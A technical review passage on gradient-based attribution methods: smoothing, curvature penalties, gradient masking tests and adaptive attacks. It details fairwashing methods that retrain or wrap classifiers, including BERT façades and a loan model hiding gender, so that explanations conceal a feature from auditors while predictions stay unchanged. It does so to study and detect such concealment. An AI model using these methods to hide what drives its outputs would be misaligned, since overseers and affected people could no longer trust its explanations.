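Smoothing can reveal a hidden dependence, but not reliably. In the two-unit network, the slope at s = 1 is zero with ReLU units but 0.44 with softplus units at β = 1, because the rounded corners extend as far as the training values. Rewriting the first unit as ReLU(20s + 10)/10, and the second in the same way, leaves the network's function unchanged but reduces the smoothed slope at s = 1 to 0.00009. The network's internal scaling therefore partly determines whether β-smoothing exposes the dependence.

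A more basic objection is that the smoothed copy may no longer behave like the model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the ReLU units of a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with softplus units. The modified network's heatmaps were extremely stable, but its accuracy on ten classes of photographs fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

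*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) suggests a likely reason. For an input of zero, ReLU outputs zero but softplus outputs log(2)/β, and these offsets accumulate. Applying n softplus functions in a row to zero gives log(n + 1)/β. The paper proposes centered softplus, which adds a normalizing term to correct the offset.

Making explanations more stable can also make them less accurate. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) tested SmoothGrad on handwritten digits, increasing its radius from 0.1 to 2.0. The maps became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input, but their infidelity, a measure of how badly they predict the effect of altering the input, first fell and then rose. Smoothing also adds little where explanations are already stable. In *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), it made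 the maps of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network harder to attack but made little difference for networks trained against such attacks.

A newer method shows the same trade-off in its formula. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the path from a baseline to the input in 200 steps. At each step they divide the change in output among the features, giving feature i the share

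wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

where gᵢ is the derivative with respect to that feature and τ is a temperature. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, so a sudden jump in one derivative has little effect. They prove that the part of the explanation's instability due to changing shares has a bound proportional to 1/τ.

Myana and colleagues tested six image classifiers on 100 ImageNet photographs, with 50 random perturbations of each. On average across three measures, their method was about 55 times as stable as the next best. But the advantage was far smaller on the measure that accounts for the overall size of the scores, at about 12-fold for ResNet-101 and only 1.4-fold for ViT-Base. On the largest absolute change, the advantage for ResNet-101 was more than 100-fold. Part of the 55-fold average therefore seems to come from spreading the scores over many pixels, so that each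 score is small. Measures of fidelity that use only the ranking of the pixels barely changed.

If we add 99 features that the model ignores to the cubic example and set the temperature τ to 3, the value used in the experiments, ordinary integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to s. The new method spreads the change across features, so s gets at most 2.1% of it at any step and about 98% goes to features with no effect, though s still ranks first. A suitable temperature depends on the size of the gradients, so this is not a fair test of the method on images, but it shows that a stable map can be a poor guide to how much a feature matters.

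### Training models with lower curvature

Smoothing an explanation does not change the model's curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) reduce that curvature by using weight decay to keep the weights small, training with softplus units, and penalizing the squared norm of the Hessian at the training images.

Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass for every input value. The researchers avoid this with a random vector v whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1:

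‖H‖² = E[ ‖H·v‖² ]

The product H·v is the gradient of v·∇g, so computing it takes only one more backward pass. With one random vector per image, the estimate of the norm was typically off by 6%. The penalty requires softplus units, because the computed Hessian of a ReLU network is zero no matter how sharp its kinks are.

They trained small CIFAR-10 networks and added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to the test images. The correlation in this table is between the gradient maps before and after adding the noise.

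| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of maps | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.75% | 0.32 | Not measurable |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.63% | 0.45 | Not measurable |
| Softplus (β = 10), weight decay | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.68 |
| The same with a weak Hessian penalty | 88.24% | 0.73 | 17.68 |
| The same with a strong Hessian penalty | 82.72% | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The Hessian penalty contributed most, and its weak form barely reduced accuracy. But the test used random noise rather than an attack, so it measures typical stability, not worst-case stability.

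The Taylor bound offers little assurance that such a network would be unable to hide its use of a feature. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels in a color image has 75 values, and changing all of them from 0 to 1 moves the input a distance of about 8.7. If the gradient starts at zero and the Hessian norm stays at 17.68, the output can change by up to 663. With a norm of 0.41, the limit is 15, which is still enough to change most classifications. The output probably changes far less in practice, because the norm combines the curvature in every direction, but the bound is too loose to be useful for input changes of this size.

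The Hessian penalty has the same loophole as a gradient penalty because it applies only at the training points. With softplus units and β = 10, the two-unit network has a slope of 0.00009 and a curvature of 0.002 at s = 1, so both penalties are almost zero there, but the curvature is 10 halfway to the center.

Mehrpanah and colleagues report that a high learning rate alone can stabilize explanations, with no penalty. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature a with respect to some weight, each training step multiplies that weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. If a exceeds 2/η, the distance grows, so a higher η restricts training to flatter minima. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine this with earlier results linking a network's sensitivity to its weights with its sensitivity to its inputs, and conclude that a higher learning rate should also lower the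 curvature with respect to the input.

Their proof, however, approximates this curvature by products of first derivatives and drops the second derivatives of the logits. It essentially bounds the size of the input gradient at the data, which an attribution penalty also limits. The proof also assumes that training is close to convergence.

The experiments measured how far an attack could turn the gradient map of a ResNet-50. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The last column shows the sensitivity to random changes rather than to an attack.

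| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity to attack | Sensitivity to random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (seeks flat minima) | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 |

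The high learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which made training roughly four times slower. But for four of the seven networks, random changes turned the map further than the attack did. If both tests allowed changes of the same size, the attack was failing on those networks, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. The attack may have failed because it differentiates log probabilities. In a ReLU network, all of their second derivatives come from the softmax, so they contain no information about the kinks and are close to zero once the softmax saturates. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two softplus networks show the same pattern. Judged by random changes, the high learning rate reduced sensitivity by about a third, rather than the five sixths measured with the attack.

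The benefits also varied with the data and the type of network. On CIFAR-10, a high learning rate reduced a smaller network's sensitivity to attack from 0.35 to 0.24, while the gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. Transformers weigh parts of the input with attention scores, which people often use as explanations. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that methods for stabilizing gradients often failed to stabilize these scores and sometimes made them less stable. They attribute this to the softmax that makes the scores add up to one. A high learning rate tends to concentrate attention on a few parts of the image, which leaves more room for an attacker to move it elsewhere.

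## How a model can be altered to conceal a feature without changing its predictions

Retraining a model gets around the curvature bounds in the previous section, because two models can agree on every realistic input and still have very different gradients. For example, a lender whose classifier uses gender could keep its decisions and change only the explanations it shows to a regulator, a practice researchers call fairwashing.

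### Why training data leave most of the gradient undetermined

In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every image. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, and since a corner pixel is always 0, its weight could be 5 or 5,000 without affecting any prediction. But that weight is also the gradient on the pixel, so a gradient heatmap of the classifier with the 5,000 weight would show a bright corner.

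Features that vary together also leave room to alter a model without changing its predictions on realistic inputs. Researchers commonly assume that real data lie on or near a data manifold, a surface whose dimension d is much smaller than the dimension D of the input space. A handwritten 7 can become thicker or more slanted and still look like a digit, but most changes to its 784 pixels produce something that nobody would write. At each point, the gradient has a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it. Predictions on realistic inputs determine only the part along the surface, because they show how the output changes from one such input to the next, while no data lie in the perpendicular directions.

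Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved an extension theorem that makes this precise. Take any smooth function f on the data surface, and choose smoothly varying slopes v perpendicular to it. Then there is a smooth function F on the whole input space that equals f everywhere on the surface and has the gradient

∇F(x) = (∇₁f(x), …, ∇_d f(x), v_{d+1}(x), …, v_D(x))

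at every point x of the surface. The first d coordinates run along the surface and the others lead away from it. The proof straightens a small patch of the surface so that the other coordinates are all zero there, and then sets

F(x) = f(x₁, …, x_d) + Σᵢ vᵢ · xᵢ, with i running from d + 1 to D

Each added term is zero on the data but adds its slope vᵢ to the model's gradient there. The rest of the proof joins the patches smoothly. Anders and colleagues suspect that geometers would find the result obvious.

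A second theorem turns this into a statement about explanations. For any classifier and any target map hᵗ, there is another classifier with the same output on all the data, whose own map h̃ satisfies

(1/D) · Σᵢ (h̃ᵢ(x) − hᵗᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

Anders and colleagues scale both maps so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which limits the squared error of each component to 1. The D − d free components match the target exactly, and only the other d can differ from it, so the mean squared error is at most d/D. For MNIST they estimated the tangent directions with d = 30, which gives a bound of 30/784, or about 0.04. The theorem covers the plain gradient, gradient times input and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

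The scaling makes this bound weaker than it looks. If the target has k components of 0.5 and is zero elsewhere, a blank map has an error of only 0.25·k/D, so it satisfies the bound for any k up to 120. The extension theorem is more worrying because it doesn't limit the size of the free slopes. If they are large enough, the part of the gradient that the predictions determine becomes negligible.

### A loan classifier that hides its use of gender

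Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that decides who gets a loan. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. The logit for approval is 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income, so the classifier discriminates heavily against women, which is visible in its weights.

Now the bank adds a third feature, taxes, which in this example always equal 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 · income − taxes is therefore zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the logit without changing any decision. The table shows how this changes the weights, and gradient times input for a man with an income of 0.5.

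| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Altered weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Original gradient times input | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Altered gradient times input | 0.9 | 200.05 | −200 |

Both classifiers give this man a 72% probability of approval and a woman with the same income 30%. Gender's weight hasn't changed either, but its share of the total absolute weight has dropped from 90% to 0.06%. Gender's bar would be too short to see on a chart scaled to the largest bar.

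Using an attribution method that satisfies completeness does not prevent the concealment here. For this classifier, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline give the same scores as gradient times input. The altered scores still add up to the correct logit, 0.95, because the huge scores for income and taxes nearly cancel.

The trick depends on an exact relation between the features. If someone's recorded taxes were 0.001 too low, the altered logit would rise by 1, enough to change many decisions. Real taxes are not a fixed share of income, and Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified. They generated artificial applicants because the licenses of the two credit datasets they first used did not let them publish the results.

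### Adding the same function to every logit

Classifiers with a softmax have a further freedom, which does not depend on the shape of the data. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding one function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

exp(S(c) + g) / Σₖ exp(S(k) + g) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k)

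The factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the predictions do not change. The loss and its gradient do not change either, but the gradient of every logit changes by ∇g, which can be anything.

This undermines a remedy from the first worked example of saturation. The logits in that example were 20s and 0, and although the probability was saturated, differentiating the first logit revealed the dependence on s. Adding −20s to both logits gives 0 and −20s. The probabilities don't change, but the first logit is now constant, so its gradient with respect to s is zero everywhere, and so are its integrated gradients. The difference between the logits is still 20s, so explaining that difference would still reveal the dependence. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is also unaffected, because it uses log probabilities.

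*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network assigned to the image, while heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same argument about pairs of models that behave identically near a given input. Explaining probabilities avoids the effect of the common shift but brings back softmax saturation. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems.

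Loss gradients can also be altered in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency wave to the loss, which greatly changes its gradient but barely changes its value, like the sine terms in earlier examples. They also note that when a network is confident, its loss gradient is so close to zero that slight noise left over from training could dominate it, even without an added wave.

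Although logit gradients can be this arbitrary, those of ordinary networks often pick out sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit roughly measures how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. In one test on CIFAR-100, they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy an ordinary network lost. The network lost less accuracy when the pixels were chosen using gradients from another network, trained with a gradient penalty, than when they were chosen using its own. This fits their view that logit gradients partly describe the data rather than the particular classifier, and they advise against using these gradients for explanations.

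### Image classifiers with altered heatmaps

The theorems show that deceptive models exist, but not that training can produce them. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already produced some by experiment. They continued training three ImageNet-trained networks with a penalty on the heatmap added to the usual cross-entropy loss. One version of the penalty lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest. Others moved the heatmap's center or pushed the heatmap toward the edge of the image.

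The table gives the results for the first version, applied to Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at a late layer of the network. The success rate is the share of 10,000 validation images whose altered heatmap met a threshold the researchers set.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 72.1% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
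| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 98.3% |

Other attempts were less successful. Moving DenseNet-121's relevance propagation maps to the edge of the image worked only 26.6% of the time, and the networks altered to fool relevance propagation or Grad-CAM lost up to 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the explanations for two classes, so that the evidence for "African elephant" would appear on a fire truck in the same picture. When they trained the networks to fool relevance propagation, the swap worked on more than 90% of test images for VGG-19 but never for DenseNet-121.

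Retraining might have changed what the networks rely on, in which case the new heatmaps would be correct. The researchers checked this for the DenseNet-121 in the table by disrupting parts of each image in the order of importance given by a heatmap and recording how quickly the prediction weakened. When they used the original heatmap, the predictions of the original and altered networks weakened almost identically. When they used the new heatmap, the prediction weakened less than with a random order. The altered network was therefore still using the old regions, and its heatmap was wrong.

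In an example closer to the hospital's marker, they altered an income classifier so that relevance propagation assigned no importance to race and sex. Accuracy stayed nearly the same. That alone doesn't prove the classifier still used the two features, because other columns might have replaced them, and the disruption test was run only on an image network.

Anders and colleagues aimed to preserve the outputs themselves as well as the accuracy. They used a loss much like the one for manipulating an image in the previous section, but adjusted the network's weights and left the images alone:

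Σₓ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ · Σₓ ‖h̃(x) − hᵗ‖²

Here g is the original network, g̃ the altered one, h̃ the altered network's explanation and hᵗ a target map in the shape of the number 42. The experiments used small networks on MNIST and on pictures of clothing, and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. On test images, the altered networks' explanations resembled the "42" with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The mean squared change in the output probabilities was around 0.001 for the small networks and up to 0.009 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy typically changed by about 0.2%, although on CIFAR-10 it fell from 92.47% to as low as 91.53%. The alteration worked on explanations from plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation.

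Averaging over noise gives mixed protection. Heo and colleagues could not change VGG-19's SmoothGrad maps convincingly without losing about 10% in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's top five guesses. But *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that small-image classifiers trained to show gradients only in the top left corner also produced meaningless SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, with no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training does not prevent manipulation either. Heo and colleagues altered the heatmaps of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 without reducing its accuracy on ordinary or attacked images.

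### A gradient penalty used to conceal

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, set out to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature, and the loss they chose is almost the same as the one for attribution regularization:

L′ = L + (α/n) · Σᵢ |∂L/∂x(i,j)|

where j is the sensitive feature and the sum runs over the n training examples. There are small differences from the penalty of Ross and colleagues. This one starts from a trained network, uses absolute values instead of squares, and differentiates the cross-entropy, which saturates when the network is confident. Still, one team used such a penalty to stop networks from relying on a feature, and another to make networks look as though they had stopped.

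Dimanov and colleagues applied the method to age, gender, race and marital status in four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and criminal records. It was very effective at making these features look less important in explanations. For gender in the income data, the average rank under integrated gradients went from 3.9 to 11.4, where 13 is the least important. The change carried over to people not in the training data.

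However, the predictions did change. Test accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature, and the altered networks made different predictions from the originals for about 7% to 19% of the people in the test data. With changes that large, the altered networks may actually have used the feature less.

Dimanov and colleagues argue that the penalty mainly flattened the gradient and left the networks dependent on the sensitive feature. The altered networks were more accurate than networks trained with that feature held constant, so they apparently got some information from it. Plots of the average output against the sensitive feature also showed that the feature's effect could change considerably after the alteration.

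Their own results contain some evidence that the penalty did reduce the model's dependence on gender. It also lowered gender's rank under LIME, from 4.4 to 10.6. LIME uses no gradients; it alters the features of an input at random, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. If switching gender had affected the output as much as before, gender's LIME rank should normally have stayed about the same. Most likely, the penalty removed part of the dependence and hid part of the rest. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the comparison that the attribution studies lacked, but it does not show how much of the original dependence survived.

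Across six measures of fairness, some altered networks became more unfair, some became less unfair, and some stayed about the same. A model can be unfair to a group without using the group feature, for example if it makes all its mistakes on that group's members. So even if a gradient of zero correctly indicates that a model doesn't use the feature, it doesn't show that the model is fair.

### Language models with a misleading second network

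Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, first tried putting a penalty on a language model's explanations, but this noticeably reduced accuracy. They then left the original model f alone and added the output of a small second network, which they call a façade:

f̃(x) = f(x) + g(x)

The façade g was trained to give nearly equal scores to all classes, so that it would hardly affect the decision, and to have a steep gradient on chosen words. The gradient of the combined model f̃ is the sum of the original model's gradient and the façade's, so the original gradient is still present, but the façade's much larger gradient overwhelms it.

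The main tests used BERT, a language model trained for several tasks. The table shows how often each method gave the highest score to the first token (a word or part of a word) before and after the façade was added.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% | 92.7% → 92.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% | 90.7% → 90.5% |
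| Answering questions | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% | 77.0% → 77.0% |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% | 95.9% → 95.5% |

The combined model gave the same answer as the original on 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of the sentence pairs, so this method changes far fewer predictions than Dimanov and colleagues' method.

Integrated gradients barely changed because the façade's output stays nearly constant along the path from the baseline to the text. Steep slopes in one direction must be offset by slopes in the other, so averaging largely cancels them out. But in the loan example, the added slopes are the same at every point of the path, so averaging doesn't remove them. Integrated gradients were less reliable when Wang and colleagues first trained the original model to have small gradients. The first token then ranked highest in 47.8% of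 sentiment examples, but in only 5.6% of sentence pairs.

Wang and colleagues tested concealment directly on the surgeon-or-physician task. They removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which encouraged the model to rely on gender. In the original model, a gender pronoun had a gradient score 15% above that of an average token. Adding a façade that directed gradients toward common words such as "the" and "of" lowered that score to 56% below average. Under integrated gradients, pronouns scored 43% above average without the façade and 54% above average with it. The researchers had trained this façade for film reviews and reused it unchanged.

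### Flattening, bending and swamping

Flattening shrinks the gradient of the concealed feature. Bending changes the value of that gradient, usually by turning the whole gradient vector toward some other pattern. Swamping leaves the concealed feature's gradient unchanged and makes the gradients of other features much larger.

| Alteration | Examples | Similar gradient masking |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | Dimanov and colleagues' penalty; the lowered pixel scores of Heo and colleagues | Defensive distillation |
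| Bending | Srinivas and Fleuret's fast wave; the "42" of Anders and colleagues | Sharp curvature after one-step adversarial training |
| Swamping | The loan classifier; Wang and colleagues' façade | None for attacks that use only signs |

A function added to every logit can do any of the three, depending on the function, but only to explanations based on logits.

Flattening is the closest to gradient masking, and it is also what an attribution penalty rewards. Bending resembles masking when the slope changes quickly near the input. If the model tilts steadily away from the data surface, its gradient correctly describes what would happen to an unrealistic input, so an attacker could use it. In the loan example, the gradient points directly at the tax figure, and slightly falsifying that figure would change the decision.

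Swamping does not lower a penalty on the marked feature's own gradient, like that of Ross and colleagues, so training with such a penalty does not encourage it. A penalty on the feature's share of the total gradient would encourage swamping. Whichever penalty is used, swamping can mislead people who read a heatmap scaled to its brightest point.

A façade can also impede attacks that choose a target by the size of the gradient, such as HotFlip, which replaces the token with the largest gradient and repeats until the prediction changes. On the original model, HotFlip needed only one replacement for 31.7% of sentiment examples. With the façade that gives the first token a large gradient, 31.4% needed two, typically because the attack used its first replacement on that token. The façade aimed at common words delayed the attack much longer.

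### What the predictions still determine

All this freedom lies perpendicular to the data surface. If two classifiers agree everywhere on the surface, their gradients along it must agree as well. Anders and colleagues therefore propose projecting each explanation onto the surface and discarding the rest. With q₁ to q_d as perpendicular unit vectors along the surface at the input x, the projected gradient is

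ĥ(x) = Σᵢ qᵢ · (qᵢ · ∇g(x))

In the loan example, the data are assumed to lie in the plane where taxes equal 0.4 times income. Projecting onto this plane turns both the original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the altered ones (0.9, 400.1, −1,000) into (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so gender is again the most important feature by far.

Nobody knows the exact surface for images, so Anders and colleagues estimated it. For MNIST and the clothing pictures, they fitted a flat, 30-dimensional surface through each image and its nearest neighbors in the training data. On CIFAR-10, even the nearest neighbors show different objects, so the researchers trained autoencoders (networks that compress an image to a short code and rebuild it) and estimated the surface from the directions in which the rebuilt image changes as the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

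After projection, the explanations of the original and altered networks looked much alike, and the "42" largely disappeared. Anders and colleagues then trained networks to falsify the projected explanations. These explanations changed far less than the unprojected ones had, even when the explanation term in the loss had more than twice its usual weight. Some manipulation remained possible, as one would expect, because training makes the two networks agree only on a finite number of images and the estimated surface is imperfect. Anders and colleagues consider the method computationally demanding and difficult to apply to data as complex as ImageNet.

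Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, overstate this work's findings by citing it as an "impossibility result" that rules out reliably telling fair models from unfair ones with a broad class of explanation methods. The theorems concern particular explanation methods and do not address fairness itself, and the same paper offers a partial remedy.

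The remedy also applies to methods that don't use gradients. Sarpong and Commey explain that LIME and the related method SHAP query a model with altered inputs that often lie off the data surface. A model can discriminate against real people but show no bias on these artificial inputs, so Sarpong and Commey recommend keeping the queries on the surface.

Another option is to train the network so that more of its gradient lies along the surface. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) measured that share as 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. During ordinary training, the share starts no better than random, rises quickly, then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. Adversarial training may help with models that no one has tampered with, but as the altered ResNet-50 showed, it does not stop someone from deliberately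 changing the heatmap.

Projection has a serious weakness with yes-or-no features. No applicant has a gender value between −1 and 1, so the loan data form two separate lines, one for each gender. Projecting onto either line gives (0, 0.086, 0.034), which removes gender from the explanation. Estimating the surface from nearest neighbors would also remove gender. Applicants of different genders are at least 2 apart and those of the same gender are at most 1.08 apart, so with enough applicants, each person's nearest neighbors all share that person's gender. Anders and colleagues avoided this problem only because they used the full plane. The cubic in the earlier section depends on the same gap, since the predictions at s = −1 and s = 1 don't determine the slope at either point.

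A different problem arises when a forbidden feature always accompanies a permitted one. Suppose that s and t are equal in every training example, as when a marker appears on exactly the X-rays that show pneumonia. Models with the scores 2s, 2t and s + t then make identical predictions on these data, and projection gives all three the gradient (1, 1). The projected gradient therefore cannot distinguish the model that uses only the marker from the one that ignores it. Telling them apart requires an input in which s and t differ, and the training data contain none.

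## Tests for dependence that the gradient does not show

Even if a marker and a disease always occur together in the training data, someone who suspects that the model uses the marker can create an image that has one without the other, for example by editing the marker out of an X-ray, and run the model on it. Research on adversarial defenses can guide such tests, because testers there had to learn to distinguish robust networks from those that withstood an attack only because their gradients were misleading.

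### Five warning signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then continue, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- An attack that cannot see the gradients beats one that can. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more.
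- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate. Every change that the smaller limit permits is still available under the larger one.

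In each case, an attacker with more information or freedom does no better than one with less, or fails at something trivial. The attack is not working properly, so its failures are not evidence of robustness. The ballot classifiers described earlier showed two of these signs at once, since the attack did worse with no limit than with a small limit.

Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case of masking. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, calls them crude because they indicate whether masking is present but don't measure how much there is. Gomes ran several attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly when the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone.

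| Training | No attack | One step | 25 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One-step adversarial, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Iterative adversarial, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Clipped weight gradients | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Input gradient penalty | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |

The network with clipped weight gradients shows how masking can go undetected. The iterative attack beat both the one-step attack and SPSA, did better with a larger limit, and succeeded on every image with no limit. Yet the network kept 11.5% accuracy under that attack and 0% under AutoAttack. Gomes therefore adds a sixth sign, a large gap between one-step attacks and stronger ones. But the ordinary network also has a gap of 28 points, so the gap must be compared with that of an undefended model.

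The last row is the most relevant to attribution regularization. This network's training penalized the gradients of all its logits, which gave strong reason to suspect masking, but its accuracy under the one-step attack was within 8.5 points of its accuracy under AutoAttack. The penalty seems to have added a little real robustness while greatly reducing accuracy. However, these attacks changed each pixel only slightly, and switching a hospital marker is a much larger change.

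Gomes also proposes numerical measures, including the gradient's average size and the cosine similarity between the gradient and the change an iterative attack finds. Gomes expects larger gradients in masked networks because the loss near an image rises and falls sharply. This fits networks after one-step adversarial training, but defensive distillation produced gradients close to zero, so gradient size alone is ambiguous evidence of masking.

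### Attacks designed for the defense

A more basic weakness of a fixed list of checks is that existing attacks and their settings come from experience with older defenses, so they may well fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe robustness as a negative goal, since a defender has to show that no attack works. They want designers to ask what could defeat their particular defense and then try it, which they call an adaptive attack. Random testing is no substitute, because if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

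*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much work this takes. The researchers circumvented thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. For each defense, they looked for possible weaknesses in the paper and code, built a loss that gradient descent could optimize, and revised it after each failed attempt.

AutoAttack is somewhat less thorough but more convenient. It combines two versions of projected gradient descent, the FAB attack, and the gradient-free Square Attack, all with fixed settings (*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, 2020). An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Using several attacks helps because some classifiers defeat one completely but not the others. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench had scored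 more than 120 defenses this way (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). It also lists the best known accuracy for each defense, which can be much lower than its AutoAttack score because a tailored attack may succeed where AutoAttack fails, as happened with "Ensemble everything everywhere".

Another approach is to test the attack itself. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it. They keep every layer of the defended network except the last. They sample random points around one test image, some well inside the permitted region and a few on its boundary, then train a new last layer to put the two groups in different classes. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, the boundary points are adversarial examples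 by construction. They also rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original layer's, because very large or small logits can defeat a weak attack.

The test then runs the original attack on the modified network, along with a random search that uses about as many queries. The random search shows whether the planted examples were too easy to find. For eleven of thirteen published defenses, the original attack failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough for the real defense, but failing it is a good reason to disregard its result.

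### The same tests for a hidden feature

Most of these checks can be adapted to test whether a model depends on a suspected feature. The table applies the adapted checks to the cubic h(s) at s = 1, where the gradient is zero even though the output depends on s.

| Test of a defense | Test of a feature | Result for the cubic |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | Gradient | 0 |
| Larger limits | Finite differences over growing steps | Slope rises from near 0 to 1.125 |
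| Iterative attack | Integrated gradients | 1 from s = 0, or 2 from s = −1 |
| Random search | Random values of s from −1 to 1 | Average change of 1 |
| Attack without gradients | Swapping s = 1 for s = −1 | Change of 2 |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack | Accuracy where s points to the wrong class | 0%, if the cubic alone decides |

A finite difference is the change in output divided by the size of the step. If s moves down from 1 by a step d, the cubic gives

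[h(1) − h(1 − d)] / d = 1.5d − 0.5d²

| Step d | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output | 0.00015 | 0.0145 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.69 | 2 |
| Change divided by d | 0.015 | 0.145 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 |

For a linear model the bottom row would be constant. Here it grows almost in proportion to d at first, which shows that the gradient is a poor guide. The network with two ReLU units is harder to detect, because its output stays the same until the step exceeds 0.5. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a classifier checks only whether one feature is above zero and the input has a value of 2. Adding a little random noise to the feature doesn't change the output. Noise wide enough to cross zero does, but it often produces inputs unlike any real data. The step therefore has to reach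 another realistic value of the feature, and swapping values does this directly.

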